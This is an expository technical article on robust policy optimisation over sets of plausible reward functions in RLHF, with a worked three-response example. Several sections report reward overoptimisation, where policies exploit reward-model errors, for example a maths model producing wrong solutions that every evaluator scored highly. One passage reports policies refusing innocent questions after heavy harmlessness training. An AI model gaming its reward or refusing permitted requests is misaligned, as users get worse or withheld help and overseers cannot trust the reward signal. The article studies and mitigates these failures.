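# Robust policy optimisation over a set of plausible reward functions: what it guarantees to each user

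## Background: learning a reward from preferences and choosing a policy

Robust policy optimisation over a set of plausible reward functions is a way to train an AI system on human preferences when those preferences leave doubt about what people value. In the usual approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers show people pairs of outputs, record which one each person prefers, fit a numerical reward function to the choices, and train the system to score highly under it. But many reward functions fit the same choices about equally well, and behaviour that scores well under one can score badly under another. The robust method keeps all the plausible reward functions and chooses the behaviour whose worst-case improvement over a fixed, known behaviour is largest. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) sets out this method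 for general reward functions, and the definitions below mostly follow that paper.

### Trajectories, policies and rewards

A trajectory $\tau$ is a complete sequence of states and actions. For a language model, it is a prompt and its complete response. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action given the states and actions so far. Together with the factors it does not control (for a language model, which prompts arrive), the policy determines a distribution over trajectories.

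A reward function $r$ assigns a number to each trajectory. Zhan and colleagues let that number depend on the trajectory as a whole instead of requiring a sum of step-by-step rewards, which suits text, since a reader usually judges an answer all at once. The expected reward of a policy is

$$J(\pi; r) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[r(\tau)].$$

The second argument matters because a policy's expected reward depends on the candidate $r$. A user's true reward $r^*$ measures how much that user values each trajectory, and nobody observes it directly. A policy's regret under a reward function is how far its expected reward falls below that of the best policy for that function.

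### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Developers do observe which of two answers an annotator prefers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use a running example from a public dataset in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer.

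The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into information about reward. It assumes that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is the logistic function of their difference in reward:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_0) = \sigma\big(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 0.8 gives 0.69, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Reward therefore has a unit of sorts, because each increase of 1 in the difference multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7.

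The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 1.8 and 1.0 predict the same choices as rewards of 101.8 and 101.0, and no number of comparisons can distinguish them. For language models the ambiguity is wider. People normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so a different constant can be added for every prompt without changing the predicted choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives a short proof. Replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + f(x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response, multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the preference probability by $e^{f(x)}$, which cancels.

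For a single reward function, the shift raises the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The shift matters when one takes a minimum over many reward functions whose levels are arbitrary, so the robust method subtracts the expected reward of a reference distribution.

### Fitting a reward, and what goes wrong when a policy maximises it

The standard fit is maximum likelihood. Among the reward functions in some class $\mathcal{G}$, take the one that makes the recorded choices most probable:

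$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{G}} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(\tau_n^{+}) - r(\tau_n^{-})\big),$$

where $\tau_n^{+}$ is the winner of the $n$-th comparison and $\tau_n^{-}$ the loser. In practice $\mathcal{G}$ is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. The nominal policy is the policy that maximises $J(\pi; \hat r)$, as if the fit were the truth.

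A toy example shows the weakness. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. A beat B in 69 of 100 comparisons, so the fit puts A's reward $\log(69/31) = 0.80$ above B's. C was compared with B once and won. The likelihood of that one result keeps rising as C's reward rises, so the fit gives C the highest reward the class allows, say 5 above B's. The nominal policy then always chooses C because of a single comparison. Even a response whose true reward is one unit below B's wins a single comparison with B 27% of the time. Among thousands of rarely compared responses, some will have won by luck, and maximising the fitted reward favours those responses.

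Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate two effects here. Suppose first that the fitted reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high fitted reward then selects partly for noise, and the true reward rises by only the fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

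of the rise in the fitted one. With equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. That is disappointing but still a gain. For the true reward to fall, something else has to happen, and their main suspect is the policy's move into regions the comparisons never covered. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the fitted reward may go on rising with length well past the point where readers lose patience.

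*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a similar case with policies trained on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When training put most of the weight on harmlessness, the policies refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals as good, but a second reward model, not used in training, scored them as bad.

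A reward model can fit well and still lead to a poor policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that when rewards are linear in known features, the fitted parameters approach the true ones, provided errors are weighted by how well the data cover them. They also construct a problem with four actions and a specific way of sampling comparisons, where the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any sample size $n$ above one. On the same problem, a policy that scores each option at its lowest value over a confidence set has regret that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, with high probability.

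Fluri and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not ensure low regret. Training error is an average over the data, so a response that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data can have an error of 5 units and add only 0.0005 to the average. If the policy then produces that response every time, the average error over its outputs is 5 units.

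### Measurements of overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of how optimising a policy against a proxy reward model affects its score under the reward the proxy was trained to imitate. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they held back a tenth for validation. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured how the policy's gold score changed.

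They optimised in two ways: reinforcement learning, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. As the measure of distance travelled they took $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new policy from the initial one. The gold score rose and later fell, along these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

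with coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted separately for each method. The first peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The best-of-$n$ form passed a fair test, since Gao and colleagues chose it on data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

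The usual safeguard is to penalise KL divergence from the initial policy during training. In this experiment, the penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Their set-up also ignores any gap between what labellers choose and what they want, so it probably understates the problem.

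Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

Does more data solve it? Slowly, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, where true rewards are independent normal draws, the achievable gain grows roughly as

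$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}},$$

with $M$ the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels and best-of-$n$ sampling, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in plain $\log M$ did nearly as well (99.0%), so the exact form is less secure than the slowness. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 and $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 1.4. Anyone who hopes to collect their way out of reward uncertainty should find that discouraging.

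Exploited errors are only one reason why a well-fitted reward can yield a poor policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every pair correctly can still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. A less accurate model can do better if it spreads its scores more widely across those responses. Fit and policy quality are also sometimes only loosely related. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences led to policies of similar quality, averaged over 12 simulated control tasks. A robust method addresses exploited errors but not slow training.

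### The robust procedure

The method of Zhan and colleagues has three steps.

1. Build a reward set $\mathcal{R}$: the reward functions that the data and the modelling assumptions leave plausible. In their version these are the functions in $\mathcal{G}$ whose log-likelihood comes within a chosen slack of the best fit.
2. Fix a reference distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, a known distribution over trajectories.
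3. Choose the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)] \Big).$$

The quantity in the large brackets is the policy's gain over the reference under $r$. The robust policy is the policy that solves the problem, and the certified gain is its smallest gain over the plausible reward functions.

In the example with three responses, let the reference be "always answer B". Suppose the reward set allows A's advantage over B to lie anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2, and C's anywhere from −1.9 to 5, independently of A's. The nominal policy, which always answers C, has a worst gain of −1.9. Always answering A has a worst gain of 0.4. A policy that answers C with probability $q$ and A otherwise has a worst gain of $0.4 - 2.3q$, so any use of C lowers the worst gain. The robust policy therefore always answers A, and the certified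 gain is 0.4. If C really is 5 units better than B, the robust policy gains around four units less than the nominal policy.

### Which worst case?

In the third step, which Zhan and colleagues call "distributionally robust", an imagined adversary picks the reward function. The same literature also uses the phrase for preference training in which the adversary picks the distribution of the data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) lets the adversary shift the training distribution by up to a fixed distance, chiefly to protect against unfamiliar prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lets it change only the preference probabilities. Neither method maximises a worst-case gain over a set of reward functions.

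"Worst-case user" is also ambiguous, and confusing its two meanings is a more serious mistake here. It can mean a single user whose true reward is unknown. The reward set then contains hypotheses about that person's reward, at most one of which is true, and taking the minimum guards against the least favourable one. The term can also mean the worst-off of many actual users, each with their own true reward. The minimum is then taken over people, so the lowest value belongs to an actual user.

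The same comparisons can come from people who share a mild preference or from people who disagree. Suppose each of 100 people compares A and B once and A wins 69 times. All of them might lean mildly towards A and choose it 69% of the time, or 69 might always choose A and 31 always choose B. A single reward function fitted to the pooled data puts A ahead by 0.80 in both cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a reward model can predict held-out preferences accurately and still systematically fail a minority of raters. More data of this kind would narrow the set of plausible reward functions around a difference of 0.80. This is correct for the first population, but for the second it excludes every reward function that ranks B above A, including those of the 31 people who prefer B.

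## Building the set of plausible reward functions

The robust policy protects a user only if that user's true reward function is in the set, which is a reason to make the set large. But the certified gain is the minimum over every reward function in the set, so each needless addition can lower it, and if the set is large enough, no policy has any certified gain. Most of the work in building the set is therefore deciding how large to make it.

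### The likelihood-based set

FREEHAND, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, begins with a reward class $\mathcal{G}$. This might be all linear functions of certain features of a response, or everything that a neural network of a given design can compute, with values between 0 and some maximum $r_{\max}$. From this class the algorithm keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is close enough to that of the maximum-likelihood fit $\hat r$:

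$$\mathcal{R} = \big\{ r \in \mathcal{G} : \ell(r) \ge \ell(\hat r) - \zeta \big\}.$$

Here $\ell(r)$ is the log-likelihood of the recorded choices under $r$, and $\zeta$ is the slackness. With $\zeta = 2$, the set contains every reward function in the class under which the recorded choices are at least $e^{-2}$ (about one seventh) times as probable as under the best fit.

This example uses the three responses A, B and C again, with slightly more data on C. A beat B in 69 of 100 comparisons, as before, and C beat B in 3 of 4. Nobody compared A with C. The best fit still puts A 0.80 above B, and C $\log 3 = 1.10$ above B, so the nominal policy again always answers with C.

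The log-likelihood of a difference $\Delta$, given $w$ wins in $m$ comparisons, is $w\Delta - m\log(1+e^{\Delta})$. If each pair's log-likelihood can be up to 2 below its maximum, A's advantage over B can be anywhere from about 0.38 to 1.25, and C's from about −1.00 to 4.19. C's range is based on four comparisons, so C could be the best response by far or clearly the worst.

Treating these two intervals as a box simplifies the set. FREEHAND applies one slackness to the total log-likelihood, so with $\zeta = 2$ the joint set is a rounded region that fits inside the box and touches each side once. It excludes the corner where A and C are both at their lowest, because the log-likelihood there is 4 below its maximum. With "always answer B" as the reference, the robust policy over the box always answers A and has a certified gain of 0.38. Over the joint set, it would answer C about 6% of the time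 and have a certified gain of 0.40, because A and C cannot both be at their worst. The box is much easier to reason about, and using it lowers the certified gain by only 0.02.

### How much slackness the theory asks for

Zhan and colleagues set the slackness to

$$\zeta = c_{\text{MLE}} \, \log\!\left( \frac{\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{G}}(1/N)}{\delta} \right),$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\delta$ is the error probability and $\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{G}}(1/N)$ measures the size of the reward class. This last quantity is a bracketing number: the smallest number of pairs of lower and upper bounds, each pair at most $1/N$ apart, such that the preference probabilities of every reward function in the class lie between the bounds of some pair. For linear rewards with $d$ features, its logarithm grows roughly like $d \log N$.

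The formula follows from a bound on a likelihood ratio. For a candidate reward function $r$ fixed before seeing the choices, the ratio is the probability of the recorded choices under $r$ divided by their probability under the true reward. Its average over the choices people might have made is exactly 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, so the log-likelihood of $r$ exceeds that of the true reward by more than $\log(1/\delta)$ with at most that probability. A union bound over $M$ candidates raises this margin to $\log(M/\delta)$, and the brackets extend the argument to infinite classes. The true reward is in the set if no candidate's log-likelihood exceeds its own by more than the slackness. This argument assumes that the true reward belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, since no amount of slackness can add a function from outside the class.

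Zhan and colleagues give no value for $c_{\text{MLE}}$, but their proof implies that a slackness of $\log(\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{G}}(1/N)/\delta) + 1.7$ is enough for the true reward to be in the set. In the running example, which has two unknowns and 104 comparisons, this slackness is too large to certify any improvement over the reference. Suppose differences can be as large as 5 in either direction and consider only the two pairs that people compared. About 42,000 brackets cover the class, and with $\delta = 0.05$ the slackness is about 15. A reward function that rates all three responses equally has a log-likelihood only 7.9 below the best fit, so it is in the set. Every policy has a gain of zero under that function, so the certified gain cannot be above zero.

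Some work on logistic models has reduced the slackness. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) uses the same kind of set, and its slackness grows like $(d+S)\log t$ rather than the $dS^3\log t$ of an earlier result. Here $S$ bounds the length of the weight vector and $t$ counts the observations. Some later papers give every constant in their formulas, so the formulas can be evaluated on the running example. With two weights, $S = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula in *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) gives a slackness of about 400. The corresponding term in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about 19, which is much smaller but still more than twice 7.9.

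The problem is worse for language models. Suppose only the last layer of a reward model is uncertain, with 4,096 weights, and that there are 100,000 comparisons. If the unstated constant in the bound for linear rewards is 1 and the weight and feature bounds multiply to 10, the slackness is around 57,000. A best fit with an average log-likelihood of −0.6 per comparison beats a reward function that rates everything equally by only about 9,300, so the set would include that function too. The formula shows what the slackness should depend on, but its value is too large to be useful, so developers choose the slackness by hand. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) define their sets in the same way in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They concede that the exact widths cannot be estimated, and replace them with tuning parameters in their experiments.

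### What membership controls

A reward function in the set fits the data nearly as well as the best fit, but the robust policy depends on rewards, not on fit. Zhan and colleagues connect the two. With high probability, every $r$ in their set satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0 \sim \mu_0,\, \tau_1 \sim \mu_1}\Big[ \big( (r^*(\tau_1) - r^*(\tau_0)) - (r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_0)) \big)^2 \Big] \;\le\; \frac{c\,\kappa^2 \log(\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{G}}(1/N)/\delta)}{N},$$

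where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the distributions that supplied the two trajectories in each comparison, and $c$ is another constant without a stated value. Membership therefore controls the average squared error in reward differences, on pairs drawn the way the data were drawn.

The factor $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope of the logistic function across the allowed range of reward differences. It is about 5 if differences stay within 1 and about 150 if they reach 5. People pick their favourite 99.3% of the time at a difference of 5 and 99.8% of the time at 6, so it takes many choices to tell the two apart. When rewards span a wide range, an estimated reward function can therefore match the choice probabilities closely and still have a large error in reward.

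Like training error, this average gives rare responses little weight. C appears in only 4 of the 104 comparisons, so setting its value 2.10 below the best fit adds no more to the average than an error of 0.42 in A's value.

The data do not constrain the rewards of trajectories unlike those they contain. Suppose the model can give a response D that nobody ever compared with anything. D does not appear in the average, so the set allows it any reward that the class allows. If the class contains every possible function, D can be the best response or the worst. A narrower class makes the set smaller by tying D's reward to the rewards of similar responses, but this knowledge about D comes from the modelling assumption and is only as reliable as that assumption.

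### An ellipsoid for linear rewards

The assumption is easiest to examine when rewards are linear, $r(\tau) = \theta^\top \phi(\tau)$, with $\phi(\tau)$ a known vector of $d$ features and $\theta$ an unknown vector of weights. Zhu and colleagues put an ellipsoid around the fitted weights $\hat\theta$:

$$\Big\{ \theta : \|\theta - \hat\theta\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le f \Big\}, \qquad f = C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

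Here $\|v\|_M$ means $\sqrt{v^\top M v}$, and $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the $n$ comparisons, where $z$ is the difference between the two feature vectors in a comparison. The weights have length at most $B$, $\lambda$ is a small positive number, and $\gamma$ corresponds to $1/\kappa$. The radius $f$ determines the size of the ellipsoid, as the slackness does for the likelihood-based set. Zhu and colleagues prove that the ellipsoid contains the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the rewards are linear in the known features and people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. They don't state a value for their constant $C$ either.

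Along a feature difference $z$, the ellipsoid lets the reward difference vary by

$$\pm f \sqrt{z^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} z}.$$

This is small when many comparisons involved responses that differed in the direction of $z$. When none did, only $\lambda$ and the bound on the weights limit it.

In the running example, each response has its own feature, and we choose the radius so that A's advantage over B is $0.80 \pm 0.43$. A has 25 times as many comparisons as C, so C's interval is five times as wide, from −1.06 to 3.26. The likelihood-based interval reached 4.19, because three wins in four are more compatible with an advantage far above the best fit than with one equally far below it. The ellipsoid is symmetric around the best fit, so it is a rough approximation when comparisons are few and results are lopsided.

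A language model has no hand-made features, but a reward model's last layer computes a weighted sum of learned ones. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton et al., 2024) holds these features fixed and puts an ellipsoid of radius $b$ around the last layer's weights. This takes little extra computation, since any trained reward model already has such a layer. The argument that the set contains the true reward is weaker than in the linear case. The paper's theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and bounds the error in the reward by the ellipsoid's width plus a constant, but the constant is left out when the set is built. So even under the paper's assumptions, the ellipsoid is only meant to contain the best last-layer weights, and the true reward may differ from what those weights produce.

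The ellipsoid's shape raises a further problem. Zhu and colleagues build their matrix from differences between the two responses in a comparison, but Zhang and colleagues sum over the responses one at a time. Suppose every comparison is between a response with features (1, 1) and one with features (1, 0), an example that Zhu and colleagues use for another purpose. The first feature is the same in both responses, so the choices carry information only about the second weight. The first weight stays as uncertain as $\lambda$ and $B$ allow in the difference-based ellipsoid, but its interval shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the ellipsoid of Zhang and colleagues. Their ellipsoid would make the value of a policy that moved to responses with features (3, 0) look well estimated, even though no comparison gives information about the effect of that change.

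Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a penalty that is less directly tied to the comparisons. They penalise a response for its distance, in the reward model's learned representation, from the responses that the initial policy tends to write, and they prove that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that representation. The distance measures how unusual a response is for the initial policy, so it can be small even for a response that people have hardly ever compared.

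The set can also be defined by a Wasserstein distance or by correlation with a fitted reward, or built for many users who share one representation. In each case, it contains the true reward only if the assumptions used to build it hold.

### Ensembles of reward models

In practice, the most common substitute for a confidence set is an ensemble of reward models $r_1, \dots, r_K$, trained with different random seeds or on different training samples, which together serve as the reward set. Pace and colleagues train each model on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn at random from the data with replacement. They measure uncertainty by the largest disagreement between any two models, multiply it by a hand-set factor and subtract the result from the average reward. They prove that this gives a lower bound on the true value, assuming the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated.

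A finite list of functions will almost never contain the true reward exactly, but the guarantee still holds if the true reward is a weighted average of the $K$ members. This is because a policy's gain is linear in the reward function, so its smallest gain over the members is also its smallest gain over all their weighted averages. However, no theorem gives the probability that the true reward is such an average, so an ensemble gives no value for the failure probability $\delta$.

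The running example shows how an ensemble can fail on small samples. Suppose five reward models each get their own bootstrap sample of the four comparisons between C and B. A model puts C below B only if its sample contains at most one win for C, which happens about 5% of the time, so there is a 77% chance that no model does. There is also a 22% chance that every sample contains at least three wins for C, in which case every model puts C at least 1.10 ahead and the minimum over the ensemble favours C just as the nominal policy does. A larger ensemble reduces this risk, so the number of models acts as a radius, but it does not give a coverage probability.

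Adding reward functions to the set does not help with an error they all share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, trained language models against ensembles of reward models and used the ensembles to pick the best of several responses. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both did better than single reward models. Neither kind eliminated the exploitation of reward errors, because all members of an ensemble had similar error patterns.

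*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a theoretical account of which errors a policy can exploit when the members' scores are averaged. An error that adds the same amount to every response to a prompt is harmless, and errors on which the members disagree cancel in the average. Averaging does not remove an error that depends on the response and is common to all members, so a policy can exploit it. Taking the minimum does not remove it either. If every member overrates long answers by 2 units, so does the lowest-scoring member.

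In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems, with an ensemble of other models judging its solutions to provide the reward. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The same late collapse occurred with a single evaluator. The ensemble had the benefit of a smoother reward curve, but the model still found wrong solutions that all the evaluators scored highly. Low disagreement between ensemble members is therefore poor evidence that the true reward is close to theirs.

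Ensembles are also limited by memory. Zhang and colleagues point out that policy training has to keep all the reward models in memory, which is impractical when the models are large, so they turned to the last layer instead.

### Sets taken from a posterior

A Bayesian set does have a probability attached. One multiplies a prior distribution over reward functions by the likelihood of the recorded choices, then takes a region that holds, say, 95% of the resulting posterior probability. If the user's reward function was drawn from the prior and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the region contains it with probability 95%. For a user whose reward function is unlikely under the prior, that probability can be far lower.

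The prior matters most where data are scarce. If the prior makes every value of C's chance of beating B equally likely, three wins in four give a central 95% interval of [−0.93, 2.89] for C's advantage, with a lower end close to that of the likelihood-based interval. If the prior also includes the equivalent of 18 imaginary comparisons, split evenly between the two responses, C's interval narrows to roughly [−0.65, 1.0]. The same change moves A's interval only from [0.37, 1.21] to about [0.28, 1.04]. If a user values C at 2 units above B, the interval from the stronger prior excludes that user's reward solely because of the judgement of whoever chose the prior.

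Developers often cannot compute the region, so they take random draws from the posterior instead. The minimum over these draws tends to fall as more are added. Under the weaker prior, C is below B in 19% of draws, so ten draws will usually include at least one that puts C below B, and some caution about C is reasonable. Among 100,000 draws, at least one almost certainly puts A below B too, and then no policy has a positive worst gain. The draws therefore need a cut-off, such as discarding the 5% with the lowest posterior probability. Otherwise, the policy's caution will depend on how many draws the developers take.

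### Choosing the radius

Every construction requires someone to choose a number, and in the running example that number determines what the policy does. The table applies different amounts of slackness to each of the two pairs, with "always answer B" as the reference.

| Slackness per pair | A minus B | C minus B | Robust policy answers | Certified gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.10 | C | 1.10 |
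| 0.5 | [0.59, 1.02] | [0.02, 2.40] | A | 0.59 |
| 2 | [0.38, 1.25] | [−1.00, 4.19] | A | 0.38 |
| 8 | [−0.03, 1.73] | [−3.37, 10.25] | B | 0 |

When the slackness is below about 0.05, the robust policy answers C, as the nominal policy does. Between about 0.05 and 7.4 it answers A, and above that only the reference is safe. Although the answer stays the same over a wide range of slackness, the certified gain changes. A certified gain of 0.59 is less likely to be true than one of 0.38 from the same data. A developer who tunes the slackness to get a high certified gain will end up with a set that is too small.

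When a difference is estimated from plenty of data, a slackness of 2 gives an interval that contains the true value about 95% of the time. With only four comparisons, the coverage depends on the true difference and can be as low as 84%. The box therefore misses at least one of the two true differences up to about a fifth of the time, even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

Checking the set against held-out comparisons, which are kept out of the fitting, relies less on theory. Each choice is only a win or a loss, so the developer needs a group of them to test whether reward differences are in their intervals. A's interval of [0.38, 1.25] corresponds to a winning probability between 0.59 and 0.78. Suppose the developer gathers 1,000 held-out comparisons of pairs for which the set implies that same range. If the favoured response wins 52% of them, the set is too small or the reward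 class is wrong. If the winning rates in many such groups all fall well inside their ranges, the developer has some reason to reduce the slackness. However, a group can pass even when none of its pairs is in the range. If half the pairs have a winning probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.40, the average is 0.675, which is inside the range.

*RewardUQ* (2026) sets out this aim for reward models that give an upper and a lower bound for each response: the bounds should be calibrated against the true preference probabilities. Many models meet only a weaker standard. *WildReward* (2026) reports calibration for reward models trained on people's everyday conversations with language models. Half of a benchmark's comparisons went to fitting the numbers $a$ and $b$ in

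$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(a \times \text{score difference} + b),$$

and the other half to measuring the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The fitted $a$ is useful for building a set. If it is 0.5, the raw reward differences are twice as large as people's choices warrant, and a radius in raw units will not mean what the formulas suppose. But a small average gap shows that the best fit is about right on average, not that the set around it has the right width.

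Conformal prediction is a more formal way to use held-out data. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) applies it to process reward models, which score partial solutions to a problem. The method trains a model on one part of the data to give a low estimate of the outcome, and uses the other part to measure how far the estimates overshoot. It then lowers all future estimates by a high quantile of those overshoots. The lowered estimate is below the actual outcome with at least the chosen probability, whatever the distribution of the data. But the method needs observed outcomes, and nobody observes a person's reward. It also requires the new case to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that the order of the cases carries no information.

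Optimising a policy breaks exchangeability because it is meant to change which responses the policy produces. Held-out comparisons come from the same source as the training data, so in the running example about 4 in 100 would involve C, while the nominal policy produces C every time. Unlabelled data do not correct this mismatch. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) combines conformal bounds with direct training on preferences, and its lower bound shows that errors in the conformal step can persist however many unlabelled examples the optimisation uses.

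New comparisons of the responses in question do help. If people compared C with B another 96 times and C kept winning three times in four, its interval at a slackness of 2 would shrink from [−1.00, 4.19] to [0.65, 1.58]. The robust policy would then answer with C, with a certified gain of 0.65.

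## Choosing the reference trajectory distribution

All the certified gains in the last table use the same reference, "always answer B". A different reference can produce a different robust policy from the same data, so the choice of reference matters as much as the choice of radius.

### Why the worst case needs a reference

Because comparisons fix only differences in reward, subtracting 1,000 from every trajectory's reward does not change a reward function's log-likelihood. If the reward class contains the shifted function, it is in the set too, and every policy's expected reward under it is 1,000 lower. An adversary who wants to minimise the raw expected reward can repeat this for ever at no cost in likelihood, so

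$$\inf_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi; r) = -\infty \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

All policies tie, and the max-min problem has nothing to recommend. Subtracting the reference's expected reward fixes this. If every reward rises by a constant $k$, then

$$\big(J(\pi; r) + k\big) - \big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)] + k\big) = J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)].$$

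The adversary can now do damage only by changing the differences between trajectories, and the comparisons limit those.

For a language model, the free constant can vary from prompt to prompt, so the reference has to cover the same prompts as the policy, in the same proportions. Suppose half of the policy's prompts are medical and half are legal, but all the reference responses answer medical prompts. The adversary can subtract 1,000 from the reward for every response to a legal prompt, which lowers the policy's expected reward by 500 and leaves the reference's unchanged. It can subtract any larger amount in the same way, so the worst case is unbounded again. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by giving each prompt its own reference response.

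With a bounded reward class, like that of Zhan and colleagues, the raw expected reward has a minimum even without a reference distribution. But if the class contains every function with values between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the adversary lowers all the rewards together until the lowest one reaches 0. The worst case then measures how much better the policy is than the trajectory the candidate reward function rates lowest, which for a language model could be a page of random characters.

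### Fixing the zero by convention

Developers can also remove the free constant by setting one response's reward to 0 under every reward function in the set. This is harmless when the set contains only one function. In a worst-case problem, it is equivalent to choosing that response as the reference, because subtracting a reward of 0 changes nothing.

The running example shows how much this choice matters. The table gives the results of maximising the worst-case raw reward under three conventions, using the box of intervals for a slackness of 2 per pair.

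| Response fixed at 0 | A's reward | B's reward | C's reward | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | [−1.25, −0.38] | [−2.25, 3.81] | A |
| B | [0.38, 1.25] | 0 | [−1.00, 4.19] | A |
| C | [−3.81, 2.25] | [−4.19, 1.00] | 0 | C |

The three rows describe the same reward functions, up to a constant, and predict the same choices. Yet the recommendation in the last row is C, which people compared only four times. This happens because fixing C's reward at 0 moves the uncertainty about C onto A and B, which then look risky, even though it adds no information about C.

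*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in an appendix. Its method treats a reward function written by a designer as evidence about what the designer wanted. A robot draws plausible reward functions from the resulting posterior and plans for the worst of them. The rewards are weighted sums of features, and the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary. If the encoding gives one of two actions a zero for every feature, the robot picks that action unless the other is better under every draw. The paper also proves that shifting the features in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged, so the problem affects only the planning. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a 2023 follow-up, lists worst-case reward and comparison with baseline features as separate ways to plan cautiously. By the argument above, planning for the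 worst-case reward also needs such a baseline, or a convention that serves the same purpose.

With trained reward models, the convention can be hard to spot. In the last-layer method of Zhang and colleagues, a response whose learned features are all zero has a reward of 0 whatever the weights. Without an explicit reference, the method therefore measures uncertainty from that point, which nobody chose and which may not correspond to any text. They say that a set of reference responses works if its average true reward is positive. But we can't tell from comparisons whether a reward is positive, because adding a constant to every reward can change its sign without changing any comparison.

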